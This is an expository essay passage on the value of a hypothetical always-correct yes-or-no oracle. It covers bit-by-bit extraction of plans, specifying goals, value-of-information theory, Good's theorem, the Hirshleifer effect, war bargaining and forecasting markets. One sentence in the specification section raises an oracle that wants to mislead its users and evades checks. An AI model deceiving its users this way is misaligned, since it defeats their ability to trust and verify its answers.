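Computer scientists call this method a search-to-decision reduction, because it turns a search into a series of yes-or-no decisions. The standard example is the satisfiability problem, which asks whether a set of conditions on true-or-false statements can all hold at once. The coalition's bill is a small instance. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 4*, extends the method to every property that a computer can check quickly, and needs n + 1 questions to find a solution of n bits. With the yes-or-no oracle, P must be exact but need not be quick to check. If the holder can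 check P, though, they can verify the finished text themselves, and the oracle can do everything that Aaronson's genie does. Aaronson remarks in *The NP genie* that hints of "hotter" or "colder" would work about as well as the genie's written answers, because the questioner could use binary search.

The method depends on being able to ask about parts of the solution. Hadzilacos gives the example of factoring. A computer can quickly tell whether a large number has factors other than 1 and itself, but no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find them, and much of cryptography relies on that. Learning that 91 has such factors does not reveal what they are. But one of them must be no larger than the square root of 91, so it lies between 2 and 9, and three more questions will find it:

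- Is there a factor from 2 to 5? No.
- Is 6 or 7 a factor? Yes.
- Is 6 a factor? No.

So 7 is one factor, and the other is 13. Many encryption keys use a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The same procedure would find the smaller prime in about 1,000 questions, or under three hours.

At ten seconds a question, a 1,000-character plan takes about 8,000 questions, or 22 hours. A megabyte, roughly the length of a long novel, takes 8 million questions and about two and a half years. These times are for an oracle that never errs. In *The entropy of lies*, Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2018) calculate how many extra questions a guesser needs when some of the answers may be false.

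The holder can also save time. Eight bits a character is wasteful, since readers can often guess the next letter. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that ordinary English contains only about one bit per letter. By trying the likeliest continuations first, the holder might get the plan in about 1,000 questions, or three hours. The holder could also ask about the digits of one particular solution, such as the first in numerical order. The questions then don't depend on one another's answers, so a thousand clerks could ask them at the same time and have the megabyte in 22 hours, if the oracle can answer that many people at once.

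### Saying what is wanted

The method will find a text with any property P, but the holder has to supply P. This is easy in factoring, where P is "divides the number and is neither 1 nor the number itself". It is also easy for mathematical proofs, because fixed rules determine whether each step is valid. In a letter, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann* (1956), the logician Gödel asked how quickly a machine could decide whether a formula has a proof n symbols long. He wrote that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n squared, machines could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions "apart from formulating the axioms". Such a machine would reduce the N steps of trying every possibility to about log N, the same kind of reduction as from 1,023 comparisons to 10 questions.

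Axioms and theorems are unusual in being exact already. "The best design for a bridge" depends on values, so whoever writes P must first decide how to weigh cost against safety, appearance and building time. Leaving a requirement out of P can be worse than stating it vaguely. Suppose the head of government asks for a plan of at most 1,000 characters that would bring the official unemployment rate below 5 per cent by the end of 2029. Conscripting the unemployed into the army might meet that description, and so might changing how the statistical office counts them. The method returns whichever qualifying text comes first in numerical order, so it ignores cost and decency unless P includes them, and it would extract a design for a weapon just as easily.

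*Asking Precise Questions*, a post by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is about this gap between what people want and what they can specify. Christiano imagines a box as clever as a million Einsteins working together for a century on every question, but able to solve only precisely specified problems. The user writes a program that scores possible answers, and the box looks for the answer with the highest score. Since the user can't ask directly for a program that plays Go well, they might ask for one that beats a particular Go program even with a nine-stone handicap, but the result might only exploit that opponent's habits and lose to everyone else. Christiano doubts that a single question to the box would solve any real problem facing humanity, though he says he may lack imagination.

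A proof can meet an exact specification and still not give mathematicians what they want. In a reply to the post, one participant predicts that the box might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 100 pages that are harder to understand than the hypothesis is to prove directly. This participant says people want to advance human mathematics. Another recalls that the first proof of the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra, relied heavily on computers, and that it took about two years for someone to present a version people could understand. A holder could add to P the condition that a typical professor of mathematics would understand the proof within a month. This condition is harder to make exact, but closer to what mathematicians want.

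The yes-or-no oracle is easier to instruct than Christiano's box, because it accepts any well-posed question and not just a scoring program. One participant objected that nobody could yet describe physical systems well enough to state the main problems of synthetic biology or nanotechnology for the box. The oracle's holder doesn't have to describe those systems. Someone who knows no biochemistry could ask for the recipe of a drug that would cure at least 90 per cent of patients with a certain cancer and seriously harm fewer than one in 1,000. The holder only has to say what counts as a cure and as serious harm, and how much harm is acceptable, though that can still be a lot of work. Another participant wanted to ask the box for the steps that would give him the best possible life, but conceded that it would be hard to devise measures of a good life that were safe to maximise blindly.

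The holder does not have to get P right at the first attempt, because single questions can test the resulting plan, such as "Would this plan raise the deficit above 3 per cent of national income?" These questions catch only the drawbacks that somebody thinks of. In the comments under *The NP genie*, Stephens-Davidowitz suggests asking more broadly whether any argument would convince us that the plan is a really bad idea. If one exists, the holder can extract it too, which takes about four and a half hours for an argument of 200 characters. Bad arguments can also convince people, so it would be wise to require that every statement in the argument be true. Stephens-Davidowitz suspects that such techniques would not be enough against an oracle that wanted to mislead its users, but the yes-or-no oracle has no goals.

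### Whether asking well requires most of the answer

Sheckley's (1953) short story *Ask a Foolish Question* is gloomier. It describes a machine called Answerer that knows everything but can reply only to valid questions. Lingman, an old biologist, has spent much of his life looking for it to find out what life and death are. Answerer tells him that his question about life has no meaning, since "life" is only part of a larger phenomenon. His partner Morran, a physicist, asks whether the universe is expanding and learns that the term does not apply. Lingman compares their position to that of a man who asks why he was born under Scorpio. No one can answer him in terms of the zodiac, because it has nothing to do with his birth. The story concludes that "in order to ask a question you must already know most of the answer".

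This argument is more convincing about explanations than about practical results. Lingman wants to understand life, and his concepts may be too crude for any true explanation to use them. A doctor in 1800 was in a similar position with tuberculosis, since he had no idea that bacteria caused it. But he could have asked whether there was a recipe that a London apothecary would understand for a medicine that would cure most people with the disease. He could already recognise a recipe, a patient and a recovery, so he could specify what he wanted while knowing almost nothing about the answer. If the oracle said "no", he could allow for a longer recipe and ask again.

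The doctor could then have asked better questions, such as whether the medicine worked by killing something alive. One participant in *Asking Precise Questions* expects this to happen on a large scale. He thinks that at some tipping point, people will be able to learn to describe more things precisely just by getting answers to precise questions. He calls this a hunch and gives no evidence for it. It is plausible for medicine, where each cure is a clue to the cause of the disease, but less so for disputes about what a good society is, because correct answers about facts don't settle how to weigh those facts.

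Asking the oracle which question to ask doesn't get around the problem. Aaronson repeats an old joke in which someone asks a wise master, "What question should I ask, and what is its answer?" The master replies that the question is the one he has just heard, and the answer is the one he is giving. To get a more useful question, the holder would have to say what it is for. The head of government could ask for a question of at most 200 characters whose correct answer would make her finance minister withdraw the labour market bill. She would still have to decide that her finance minister's judgement was the one to rely on.

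A source that replied in whole documents would need equally exact instructions, or would have to guess what the holder meant. It would save 22 hours on a 1,000-character plan, but specifying what the plan should achieve would be just as hard. The number of questions, the time available and the ability to specify what is wanted therefore limit the holder much more than the form of the answers does. The form matters most in an emergency. A finance minister who has ten minutes to respond to a bank run can ask 60 questions at ten seconds each. That is more than enough to find the best option on any list her staff could have prepared, but at eight bits a character, 60 answers would spell out only seven characters of a new plan.

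## What a correct answer is worth to a decision

A finance minister who can ask only 60 questions before the banks open has to choose them well, and the number of bits an answer carries is a poor guide to which questions to ask. *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper by Howard reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, makes this point about Shannon's theory. Under that theory, if losing all your money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally likely, news of either carries the same amount of information. Howard's measure therefore includes consequences as well as probabilities.

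Suppose a government can buy a stockpile of drugs against a disease for 100 million euros. An outbreak would cost 400 million without the stockpile and nothing with it, and its probability is 0.2. Buying costs 100 million whatever happens. Not buying has an expected cost of 0.2 × 400 = 80 million, so a government without an oracle should not buy. A government that can ask "Will there be an outbreak?" buys only after a "yes", which brings the expected cost down to 0.2 × 100 = 20 million. The answer is therefore worth 80 − 20 = 60 million euros. In general:

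> Value of an answer = (probability of "yes" × best expected result after "yes") + (probability of "no" × best expected result after "no") − best expected result without asking

The value changes a great deal with the probability of an outbreak:

| Probability of an outbreak | Expected cost without the answer (€ million) | Expected cost with the answer (€ million) | Value of the answer (€ million) | Information in the answer (bits) |
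|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 20 | 60 | 0.72 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 25 | 75 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.47 |

At a probability of 0.01 the answer is worth only 3 million, because the government would skip the stockpile anyway and nearly always be right. The answer is worth most at 0.25, where buying and not buying have the same expected cost. At 0.5 it provides more information but is worth less, because the government would buy the drugs anyway and the answer helps only if it is "no", by saving the price of the drugs.

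An answer that cannot change the choice is worth nothing. If the stockpile cost 500 million, the government would not buy it even if an outbreak were certain, so it would have no reason to ask. It would also have no reason to ask if the law required it to buy, or if the answer would come after the manufacturer had stopped taking orders. A correct answer about the labour market reform is worth nothing to a head of government who will pass the bill regardless, but it is worth 2 billion euros to one who would act on it, because it avoids a loss of 5 billion in 40 per cent of cases.

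Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. The company's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million euros, and the lowest rival bid is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2 million. The company's best bid is 1.25 million, which gives an expected profit of about 281,000 euros. Knowing its own cost beforehand would add only about 10,000, but knowing the lowest rival bid would add another 281,000, because the company could decide whether to win and, if so, bid just below its rival. Knowing both would add about 302,000, more than the two separate gains combined, because a company that knows only the rival bid can still win a contract that costs more to carry out than it brings in.

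Finding the lowest rival bid exactly would take many yes-or-no questions, but one well-chosen question provides a third of the value of knowing it. The company could ask, "Is the lowest rival bid above 1.5 million?" If the answer is "yes", it bids 1.5 million and is sure to win. If the answer is "no", it bids 1 million and wins one time in three. Its expected profit rises by about 94,000 euros. Asking "Is the lowest rival bid above 1 million?" halves the possibilities and provides a full bit of information, but adds only about 31,000 euros. Halving is the quickest way to identify something, but someone with few questions left should ask whichever one would most improve the decision.

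### Why a free answer cannot hurt in expectation

None of these answers had a negative value. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that this is true in general for a rational person deciding alone. He was responding to a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A horse may have one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything known about the race. Ayer asked why a bettor should prefer the second probability if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good replied that the bettor can expect to do at least as well by using the extra evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that others had reached similar results earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson in a 1931 paper about repeated bets.

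The proof has five steps:

1. If the holder does not ask, she takes the action with the highest expected value on her present probabilities. Call this action the default. In the stockpile example, it is not buying.
2. After any answer, she can still take the default. She switches only if another action now looks better, so her choice after each answer is at least as good as the default would be, given what she then knows.
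3. Before she asks, she does not know which answer she will hear, so she averages over the answers according to their probabilities. Since her choice is at least as good as the default after each answer, it is also at least as good on average.
4. Averaged over the answers, the default is worth exactly what it was worth without asking, because the probabilities she would have after each answer average out to her present ones. The probability of an outbreak becomes 1 after a "yes" and 0 after a "no", and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2.
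5. Asking is therefore at least as good as not asking. It is strictly better unless the default would still be a best choice after every answer she might hear.

Mathematically, the proof rests on one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the probability of answer k multiplied by the expected value of action j after that answer. Then

> Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The left side is the value of asking first, and the right side is the value of choosing without asking. For the stockpile, with costs written as negative numbers in millions of euros, f has four values:

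| | "Yes" (probability 0.2) | "No" (probability 0.8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy | −20 | −80 | −100 |
| Do not buy | −80 | 0 | −80 |

Without asking, a government has to choose one row, and the better row totals −80. If it asks, it can choose the better entry in each column, −20 and 0, for a total of −20. Choosing column by column can never do worse than choosing a whole row.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

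- The answer costs nothing, including time and distress.
- The holder has exact probabilities and values, revises the probabilities correctly when she hears the answer, and then takes the best action.
- She has the same options after asking as before.
- Asking does not affect the events that determine how well each option turns out.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the general conclusion false and examines what the proof assumes. Answers about one's own choice, such as the one that misled the baseball bettor, are an obvious problem.

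A free, correct answer can make a decision worse when the decision-maker lacks exact probabilities. Take a cautious bettor who has no idea whether a rival firm's prototype works, and who judges any bet by the lowest expected value her uncertainty allows. She would accept Gallow's $50 bet that a fair coin will land heads, which is worth $25 on average. But suppose the oracle first tells her whether exactly one of two things is true: that the coin will land heads, or that the prototype works. If the answer is "yes", heads is as likely as the prototype failing. If it is "no", heads is as likely as the prototype working. Either way, she no longer has any idea how likely heads is, so she refuses a good bet she would have taken without the answer.

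*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem does not extend to people with imprecise beliefs like hers, at least under the plausible existing theories of how such people should choose. This seriously limits the theorem's use to executives, who rarely have exact probabilities. The oracle's holder can often avoid the problem by asking a more direct question, in this case "Will the coin land heads?"

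### True answers that point the wrong way

Good's theorem is about averages, so a true answer can still lead to a worse result than no answer. Suppose this year's strain of the disease has a one-in-ten chance of resisting the drugs in the stockpile. The government asks whether there will be an outbreak, hears "yes" and spends 100 million euros on drugs that turn out to be useless. If it had not asked, it would have saved the money.

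Asking was still a good decision. In 100 such cases, the government would be 300 million better off in 18 and 100 million worse off in 2, so the answer is worth 0.18 × 300 − 0.02 × 100 = 52 million on average. Also asking whether the strain is resistant would add 2 million by preventing the useless purchases. Asked alone, that second question would be worth nothing, because a government that did not know whether an outbreak was coming would not buy the drugs anyway.

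This calculation is possible because the government knew that resistance was a risk, which it might never have thought of. In *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom (2014) uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea or fact that would overturn one's conclusions about what to aim for, not merely adjust them. He gives the analogy of a hiker who is calculating how much water to carry when he notices that his compass needle has come loose. The hiker could be walking in the wrong direction even if his calculations are correct.

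Several crucial considerations in a row can point in alternating directions, which Bostrom calls a deliberation ladder. One of his examples, which draws on Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*, is about funding nanotechnology, the construction of materials and machines at the scale of molecules. As questions to an oracle, its steps look like this:

| Question | What a "yes" suggests |
|---|---|
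| Would nanotechnology greatly improve medicine, manufacturing and energy? | Fund it |
| Could people use it to make new weapons of mass destruction? | Do not fund it |
| If responsible countries held back, would irresponsible people develop it? | Fund it |
| Are the responsible countries far enough ahead without extra money? | Do not add funding |
| Will serious work on the dangers begin only once a large project is under way? | Start a large project early |
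| Could other technologies reduce the dangers if they came first? | Oppose extra funding |
| Would opposition alienate scientists whose help is needed to make the technology safe? | Work with them instead |

The oracle could answer "yes" to all seven questions. A government that stopped asking after the fifth would start a large project, but one that stopped after the sixth would oppose it. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the series ends with the last step he gives.

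Unlike a panel of experts, the oracle offers a way off the ladder. Instead of asking about one consideration at a time, the government could ask, "Would doubling our nanotechnology budget this year reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills a billion people before 2100?" A correct answer takes every relevant consideration into account, including those nobody has thought of. Bostrom says people need intermediate goals that are easy to recognise from a distance, because they cannot tell which actions would maximise expected value. For example, they can easily see which actions would increase the number of people in a room, but not whether more people would be a good thing. The oracle's holder can ask directly about a distant goal, as long as she can define it. Defining it may be the hardest part, and Bostrom thinks difficulties in understanding the goal are one reason ladders arise.

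He expects fewer reversals when people pursue ordinary goals, such as a healthy family or a successful career, because billions of people have already pursued them and learned from the results. If he is right, a firm that wants to remain profitable next year can rely on narrow questions more safely than a government trying to benefit distant generations. He recommends that people who suspect they have missed something avoid hasty actions they cannot undo. He also recommends changing one's estimates by less than a striking new argument seems to require, because another argument may follow. This advice also applies to the oracle's holder, because even when she is certain of the answer, she cannot be certain which policy follows from it.

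### How far ahead the oracle needs to see

Actions that can be undone also reduce the need to know the distant future. Suppose the manufacturer needs a year's notice to supply the stockpile for 100 million euros, but will deliver it within a week for 130 million. An oracle that can predict a year ahead is worth 60 million, as before. An oracle that can predict only a week ahead lets the government wait and place a rush order if an outbreak is coming, at an expected cost of 0.2 × 130 = 26 million, so it is worth 80 − 26 = 54 million, or 90 per cent as much. The week-ahead oracle would be worth only 20 million if rush orders cost 300 million, and nothing if they were impossible.

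*Valuing Predictability* (Millner and Heyen, 2017) models this trade-off mathematically. The decision-maker loses money when her activities do not suit current conditions. She can change them in each period, but one large change costs more than several small ones. She also receives new forecasts of every future period as time passes. If changes are cheap or she cares little about the future, forecasts of more distant periods are worth less. If changes are expensive and she cares more about the future, the value of forecasts first rises with distance and then falls. Even then, the most valuable forecasts are often for only a few periods ahead, because she will get better forecasts of distant periods as they approach. The published version, *Prediction* (2021), describes short-run predictions as a partial substitute for long-run ones.

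Millner and Heyen apply the model to forecasts of Atlantic hurricane paths. Between 1970 and 2015, errors fell most in the longest-range forecasts. But for moderately flexible decision-makers, much of the gain in value came from smaller improvements in short-range forecasts. Improvements in forecasts of more than 96 hours accounted for less than 15 per cent of the gain, even for decision-makers whose plans were very costly to change.

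They also retell a story from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who was a military weather forecaster in the Second World War. His colleagues found that their month-ahead forecasts were no better than chance and asked to stop making them. They were told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, Millner advises thinking about which information would be useful, not just about what one doesn't know.

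These results are encouraging for anyone who doubts that there are facts about the distant future for an oracle to report. A firm that can hire and dismiss temporary staff every month needs to know little about demand in five years' time, though a firm about to build a nuclear power station needs to know much more. The results are less helpful to heads of government because the model assumes that decision-makers don't influence the conditions they are trying to predict. Millner and Heyen say the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than a world deciding how much greenhouse gas to emit. The model also treats all mismatches of the same size as equally harmful, so it is little help in assessing rare disasters.

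### When other people hear the answer

In Howard's example, the rivals bid the same amounts whether or not the company consults a clairvoyant, but real competitors might change their bids. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* extends his theory to cases in which gathering information changes what competitors do. Good's theorem does not cover these cases, and an answer that benefits one holder may be worthless or harmful to a group.

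Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, gives an example in which each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if conditions are good or 80 if they are bad. The probability of good conditions is 0.6. People can trade promises of next year's corn. A promise of one unit if conditions are good costs 0.3 units of present corn, and a promise of one unit if they are bad costs 0.5.

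Suppose one person secretly learns that conditions will be good. She sells her claim to 80 units in a bad year, which she knows is worthless, for 80 × 0.5 = 40 units of present corn. She uses the corn to buy promises of 40 / 0.3 = 133 more units in a good year, so she ends up with 333 units instead of 200. If she learns that conditions will be bad, the same method gives her 200 units instead of 80.

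If everyone learns the same fact at once, nobody gains. Promises for the year that will not happen become worthless before anyone can sell them, and each person ends up with their own 200 or 80 units. Hirshleifer concludes that a community in this position should pay nothing for a public forecast, even though each member would pay a lot for a private one. The gain from a private forecast comes entirely from other people. Someone who trades on one even has a reason to announce it after buying promises, because the announcement raises their price.

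This conclusion depends on Hirshleifer's assumption that people can only exchange what they have and cannot even store corn. If they could store it, or invest present corn in different ways, a public forecast would benefit the community by helping people prepare, but a private forecast might not. In his version with investment, someone who knows that conditions will be good still invests for a bad year, because she can sell the resulting promises for more at the old prices. A firm with a secret oracle could therefore become much richer without making anything more useful than before.

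Public foreknowledge can even do harm, which economists call the Hirshleifer effect. Ten households might each own goods worth 100,000 euros and know that a flood will destroy everything one of them owns, but not which one. If they agree to share the loss, each is certain to keep 90,000. Otherwise, each has a one-in-ten chance of losing everything. How bad that risk is for them depends on how much they dislike risk. If they value wealth by its square root, facing the risk alone is only as good as having 81,000 for certain, so the agreement is worth 9,000 euros to each household.

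Now suppose that, before anyone signs, the oracle reveals which household will suffer the loss. The other nine no longer have a reason to share the loss, and nobody will insure the tenth. All ten would have preferred beforehand that nobody ask, because the answer prevents an agreement that would have benefited all of them, even though no household has made a mistake.

The answer would be useful if the threatened household could act on it. Given the same attitude to risk, a public warning is better than insurance without a warning if it lets the household save more than about 24,000 euros' worth of goods. The households do best if they sign the insurance agreement before they ask the oracle. If the warning then saves 60,000 euros' worth of goods, the group loses only 40,000 euros and each household keeps 96,000. A government with a public oracle could achieve this by making insurance compulsory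 before asking who would need it. The United States protects health insurance in a similar way by barring insurers from using genetic test results to set premiums.

### Whether a shared oracle would prevent wars

Shared knowledge helps more when people fight because they disagree about facts. The political scientist James Fearon asks in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why governments fight when a peaceful settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth 100. Each would suffer losses worth 10 in a war, which A would win with a probability of 0.6. A can expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is at least as good as war for both countries.

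One of Fearon's explanations is that governments have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. If A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8 while B thinks A's chance is only 0.4, A expects 70 from war and B expects 50, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. Talking may not help, because each government benefits from exaggerating its strength and its willingness to bear the costs of fighting. *The Value of Information in War* quotes the political scientist Hein Goemans, who says that people learn things on the battlefield that they cannot learn any other way.

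If both governments trusted the oracle, they could learn these things from it without a battle. They could ask whether A's chance of winning is above one half, then whether it is above three quarters, and so on. They could also ask whether B would rather fight than accept 35. Short answers help here because a general who explained why his side was strong might have to reveal where its submarines were, which would weaken it. The oracle can confirm that A's chance is above one half without revealing anything else, provided the governments agree not to ask about the submarines.

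They might also prefer not to ask who would win. If the oracle said that A would win, A could expect 90 from war and B would expect to lose 10, so A could demand nearly all the territory. If it said that B would win, B could do the same. Without the oracle's answer, a settlement based on each side's chances would give both a share, much like the households' insurance.

Fearon's other main explanation is that governments cannot always make binding promises. Correct answers help much less with this problem. Suppose the territory yields 100 in each of the next two decades, and a war now would decide who owns it for both decades. A has a 0.8 chance of winning a war today, but B is growing stronger, and in ten years A's chance will be only 0.2. From war now, A can expect 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 and B 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30. A deal that gave A 160 and B 40 would be better for both.

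But A can receive at most 100 in the first decade, so B would have to give A 60 in the second. By then B could expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70 from war, more than the 40 the deal leaves it, so it would break its promise. A could keep at most 30 in the second decade, for a total of 130. Since A expects 150 from war now, it attacks.

Neither government is wrong about any of these numbers. The oracle cannot give B a reason to keep a promise that B will later want to break, so if A asks whether B will keep its promise, the answer will be "no", which only confirms that A should attack. The oracle could even cause the war if A hadn't realised how strong B would become. The oracle would help if B were going to keep its word but couldn't prove it. It could also support an arms treaty by answering "Has B built more missiles than the treaty allows?" every month, so that A could respond to cheating before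 it became dangerous.

### Secret, private and public oracles

Whether other people know about the oracle can matter as much as its answers. In auctions of drilling rights, for example, companies bid without knowing how much oil there is. Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three oil-industry analysts, warn in Howard and Matheson's collection that the winner tends to be the company that most overestimates the oil. At a 1969 sale in Alaska, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million.

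Suppose a tract is equally likely to be worth 100 million euros or nothing. Several companies compete in an open auction, where the price rises from a minimum of 10 million until only one bidder remains. Without an oracle, they bid up to the average value of 50 million. One company then acquires an oracle. The table gives the average gain or loss for each party, in millions of euros:

| | Oracle's holder | Other bidders together | Seller |
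|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Secret oracle | 25 | −25 | 50 |
| Known oracle, private answers | 45 | 0 | 5 |
| Public answers | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the oracle is secret, the other companies still bid up to 50 million. The holder outbids them when the tract is valuable and lets one of them buy it when it is worthless. If the other companies know about the oracle but cannot hear its answers, they stop bidding, because the holder would let them win only worthless tracts. The holder then buys valuable tracts for the minimum price. If the answers are public, everyone bids up to 100 million for a valuable tract and nobody bids for a worthless one, so the holder has no advantage.

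The gains always add up to 50 million because the oracle does not change how much oil there is. It only changes who benefits, as in Hirshleifer's example without investment. If the buyer of a worthless tract would otherwise spend money drilling it, only a public answer, not a secret one, would also prevent that waste.

In this auction the holder gains by letting its rivals know about the oracle, but in other markets it would lose by doing so. An insurer that knew a household had an oracle would refuse to sell it flood insurance, because the household would only want to buy if it expected a flood. To get insurance at the usual price, the household would have to keep the oracle secret. That would be hard, because people notice when somebody is always right. In the Second World War, British forces used decoded messages to find enemy supply ships, and often sent a reconnaissance plane over the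 ships before attacking so that the enemy would think the plane had found them.

A secret oracle could also make war more likely. Suppose A uses its oracle to learn how to raise its chance of winning to 0.9, while B still believes A's chance is 0.6. A now expects 80 from war and will not accept less, but B will concede at most 70. A could reveal the oracle to prove its strength, but B might not believe it. If B did believe it, B would face a rival that could become stronger with every question and could not commit to stop asking. B would then have the same reason to attack early that A had when B was the growing power. Giving B equal access to the oracle would remove that reason, but A would have to give up its advantage.

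## From true answers to better executive decisions

A head of government who has the oracle may decide no better than before if she asks about the wrong things or ignores the answers. The argument about decisions rules this out with its fourth premise, that executives ask the right questions and act on the answers. This is a strong assumption, because making a decision involves much more than predicting results.

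### The steps of a decision

Somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can ask the oracle about it. A former senior policy adviser at the British Treasury, who now runs a forecasting organisation, writes that senior officials often don't know which risks to look at. People who build AI forecasting tools told him their users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

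A yes-or-no oracle answers only what it is asked, but its holder can ask very broad questions, such as "If we change nothing, will any single event kill more than 1,000 people in this country within a year?" If the answer is "yes", four more questions give the month of the first such event. Another four give the region, if the country has 16 regions, and five more give the cause, if it is on a list of 32. The whole search takes little more than two minutes. But a broad question detects only the kind of trouble it describes. This one would miss a slow decline in children's reading, so someone has to think of asking about that separately.

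The next step is to form options. One reader who disagreed with the former Treasury adviser argues that people work out what the problem is and how to solve it at the same time, rather than choosing from set answers as in a multiple-choice test. A driver who knows only that he has a 99 per cent chance of turning left without being hit does not know whether he will hit a pedestrian. IFP's *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023) quotes a forecaster's account that during the pandemic Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found forecasts less useful than explanations of what was going on, which helped people think about what they could do.

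The oracle's holder could extract an explanation or a plan one bit at a time, but a single answer can also help at this stage. If her staff have prepared ten versions of the labour market reform, she can ask whether any plan of at most 1,000 characters would, at no extra cost, create 50,000 more jobs than the best of them. The staff can stop looking if the answer is no, while a yes means they have missed something, which human advisers can rarely say with confidence.

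Then she has to choose a goal. Lagerros's *Conversation on forecasting with Vaniver and Ozzie Gooen* gives the example of the website LessWrong, whose team could try to forecast how many posts the site would publish. Vaniver doubted that this would tell them whether the site was any good. Spokojny (2022), in *Forecasting in Policymaking*, recommends stating goals as outcomes that will clearly either happen or not, and ranking them if they compete. The oracle can show whether a ranking is necessary, though it can't supply one. If no plan would bring unemployment below 5 per cent while keeping the deficit below 3 per cent of national income, the head of government has to decide which she cares about more. If such a plan exists, her ministers may not need to argue over which goal to put first.

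Correct answers help most with predicting results. Human forecasters often have to break a plan into parts, as Spokojny does with the American plan to send weapons to Ukraine:

1. The United States sends the weapons.
2. Ukrainian soldiers learn to use them.
3. Enough of the weapons reach the battlefield.
4. They make Ukrainian forces more effective.
5. This undermines Russia's strategy.
6. Ukraine wins the war.

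If each step had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the whole plan would have only a 53 per cent chance. The oracle could say at once whether sending the weapons would lead to victory by a given date. If the answer was no, three more questions would find the first step that would fail, starting with whether the plan would get past step 3. The planners could then change that step and ask again.

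Choosing should be easy once the holder has a goal and knows the results, but politics can still interfere. The former Treasury adviser says that many political decisions do not depend on how accurate the predictions are. He recommends agreeing beforehand which forecasts would lead to which actions. For example, a cabinet could agree to drop the reform if the oracle answers that it will not lower unemployment. Ministers who disliked this rule would have to object before they knew which side the answer would favour.

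Finally, somebody has to carry out the decision. The oracle cannot train staff or install computers, but it can reveal problems that managers are hiding or have not noticed. If 256 job centres must be ready for the reform on 1 January, an executive can ask whether all of them will be. If the answer is no, eight more questions are enough to find one that won't be.

Employees often give their superiors too optimistic a picture. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) studied markets in which Google's employees bet on future events. Prices were too optimistic, especially on days when Google's shares were rising, and new employees tended to bet optimistically. An executive who could ask the oracle would not have to correct for this optimism.

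### What governments and firms did with forecasts

No executive has had a perfect oracle, so the nearest evidence comes from forecasts. The US intelligence community ran a prediction market in which analysts used points instead of money to trade shares in the answers to questions about world events. The price of a share served as the group's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct. Thousands of people took part, several hundred of them regularly.

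Researchers compared the market's forecasts with those in the written reports that intelligence agencies normally produce. They took 99 forecasts from 41 reports published between October 2012 and May 2014, and the market's administrators posted them as questions. The reports expressed likelihoods in words instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts estimated the probabilities they implied. If an event that happened counts as 100 per cent and one that did not counts as 0, the market's forecasts were off by 30 percentage points on average and the reports' forecasts by 42.

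A critic who reanalysed the data was not convinced that the market had beaten the reports. The five readers had made their own forecasts before opening each report, and their estimates of what the report implied correlated strongly with those forecasts. Their own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The comparison may therefore mainly show that it is hard to turn someone else's written analysis into a number.

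That difficulty is a good argument for yes-or-no answers. For 83 of the questions, at least two readers of the same report estimated the probabilities, and on 22 of these their estimates differed by 50 points or more. A minister can take the statement that an attack "cannot be ruled out" as a warning or as reassurance, whereas "yes" is harder to misread if the question was clear.

The American agencies ended the market despite its results, and the British government closed an internal forecasting market of its own. Spokojny cites a study of two American forecasting efforts which found that policymakers had essentially ignored their forecasts. *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022) reported that the US National Intelligence Council planned to pilot a new platform after earlier attempts to establish one had failed.

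Firms have a similar record. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) examined markets at Google, Ford and a third, unnamed company, where employees bet on matters such as sales, launch dates and demand for product features. The markets' forecasts were more accurate than those of the firms' own experts, with an average squared error up to 25 per cent lower. This was despite two reasons to expect poor forecasts: such markets have few traders, and some of those traders have a stake in the result.

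Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015) presented the study as a success. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), the economist Robin Hanson replied that whether the markets had worked depended on what "worked" meant, because the companies had discontinued them. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* calls the record of corporate markets mixed.

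Part of the explanation is that people do not know what to do with a probability. Gooen, the other speaker in the conversation that Lagerros edited, says many businesses that receive a number like 87 per cent have no way to connect it to the rest of their work. The former Treasury adviser worked with ministers who could not read a graph properly. He expects a minister's private office or a senior official to send back a submission containing a bare percentage for being too technical.

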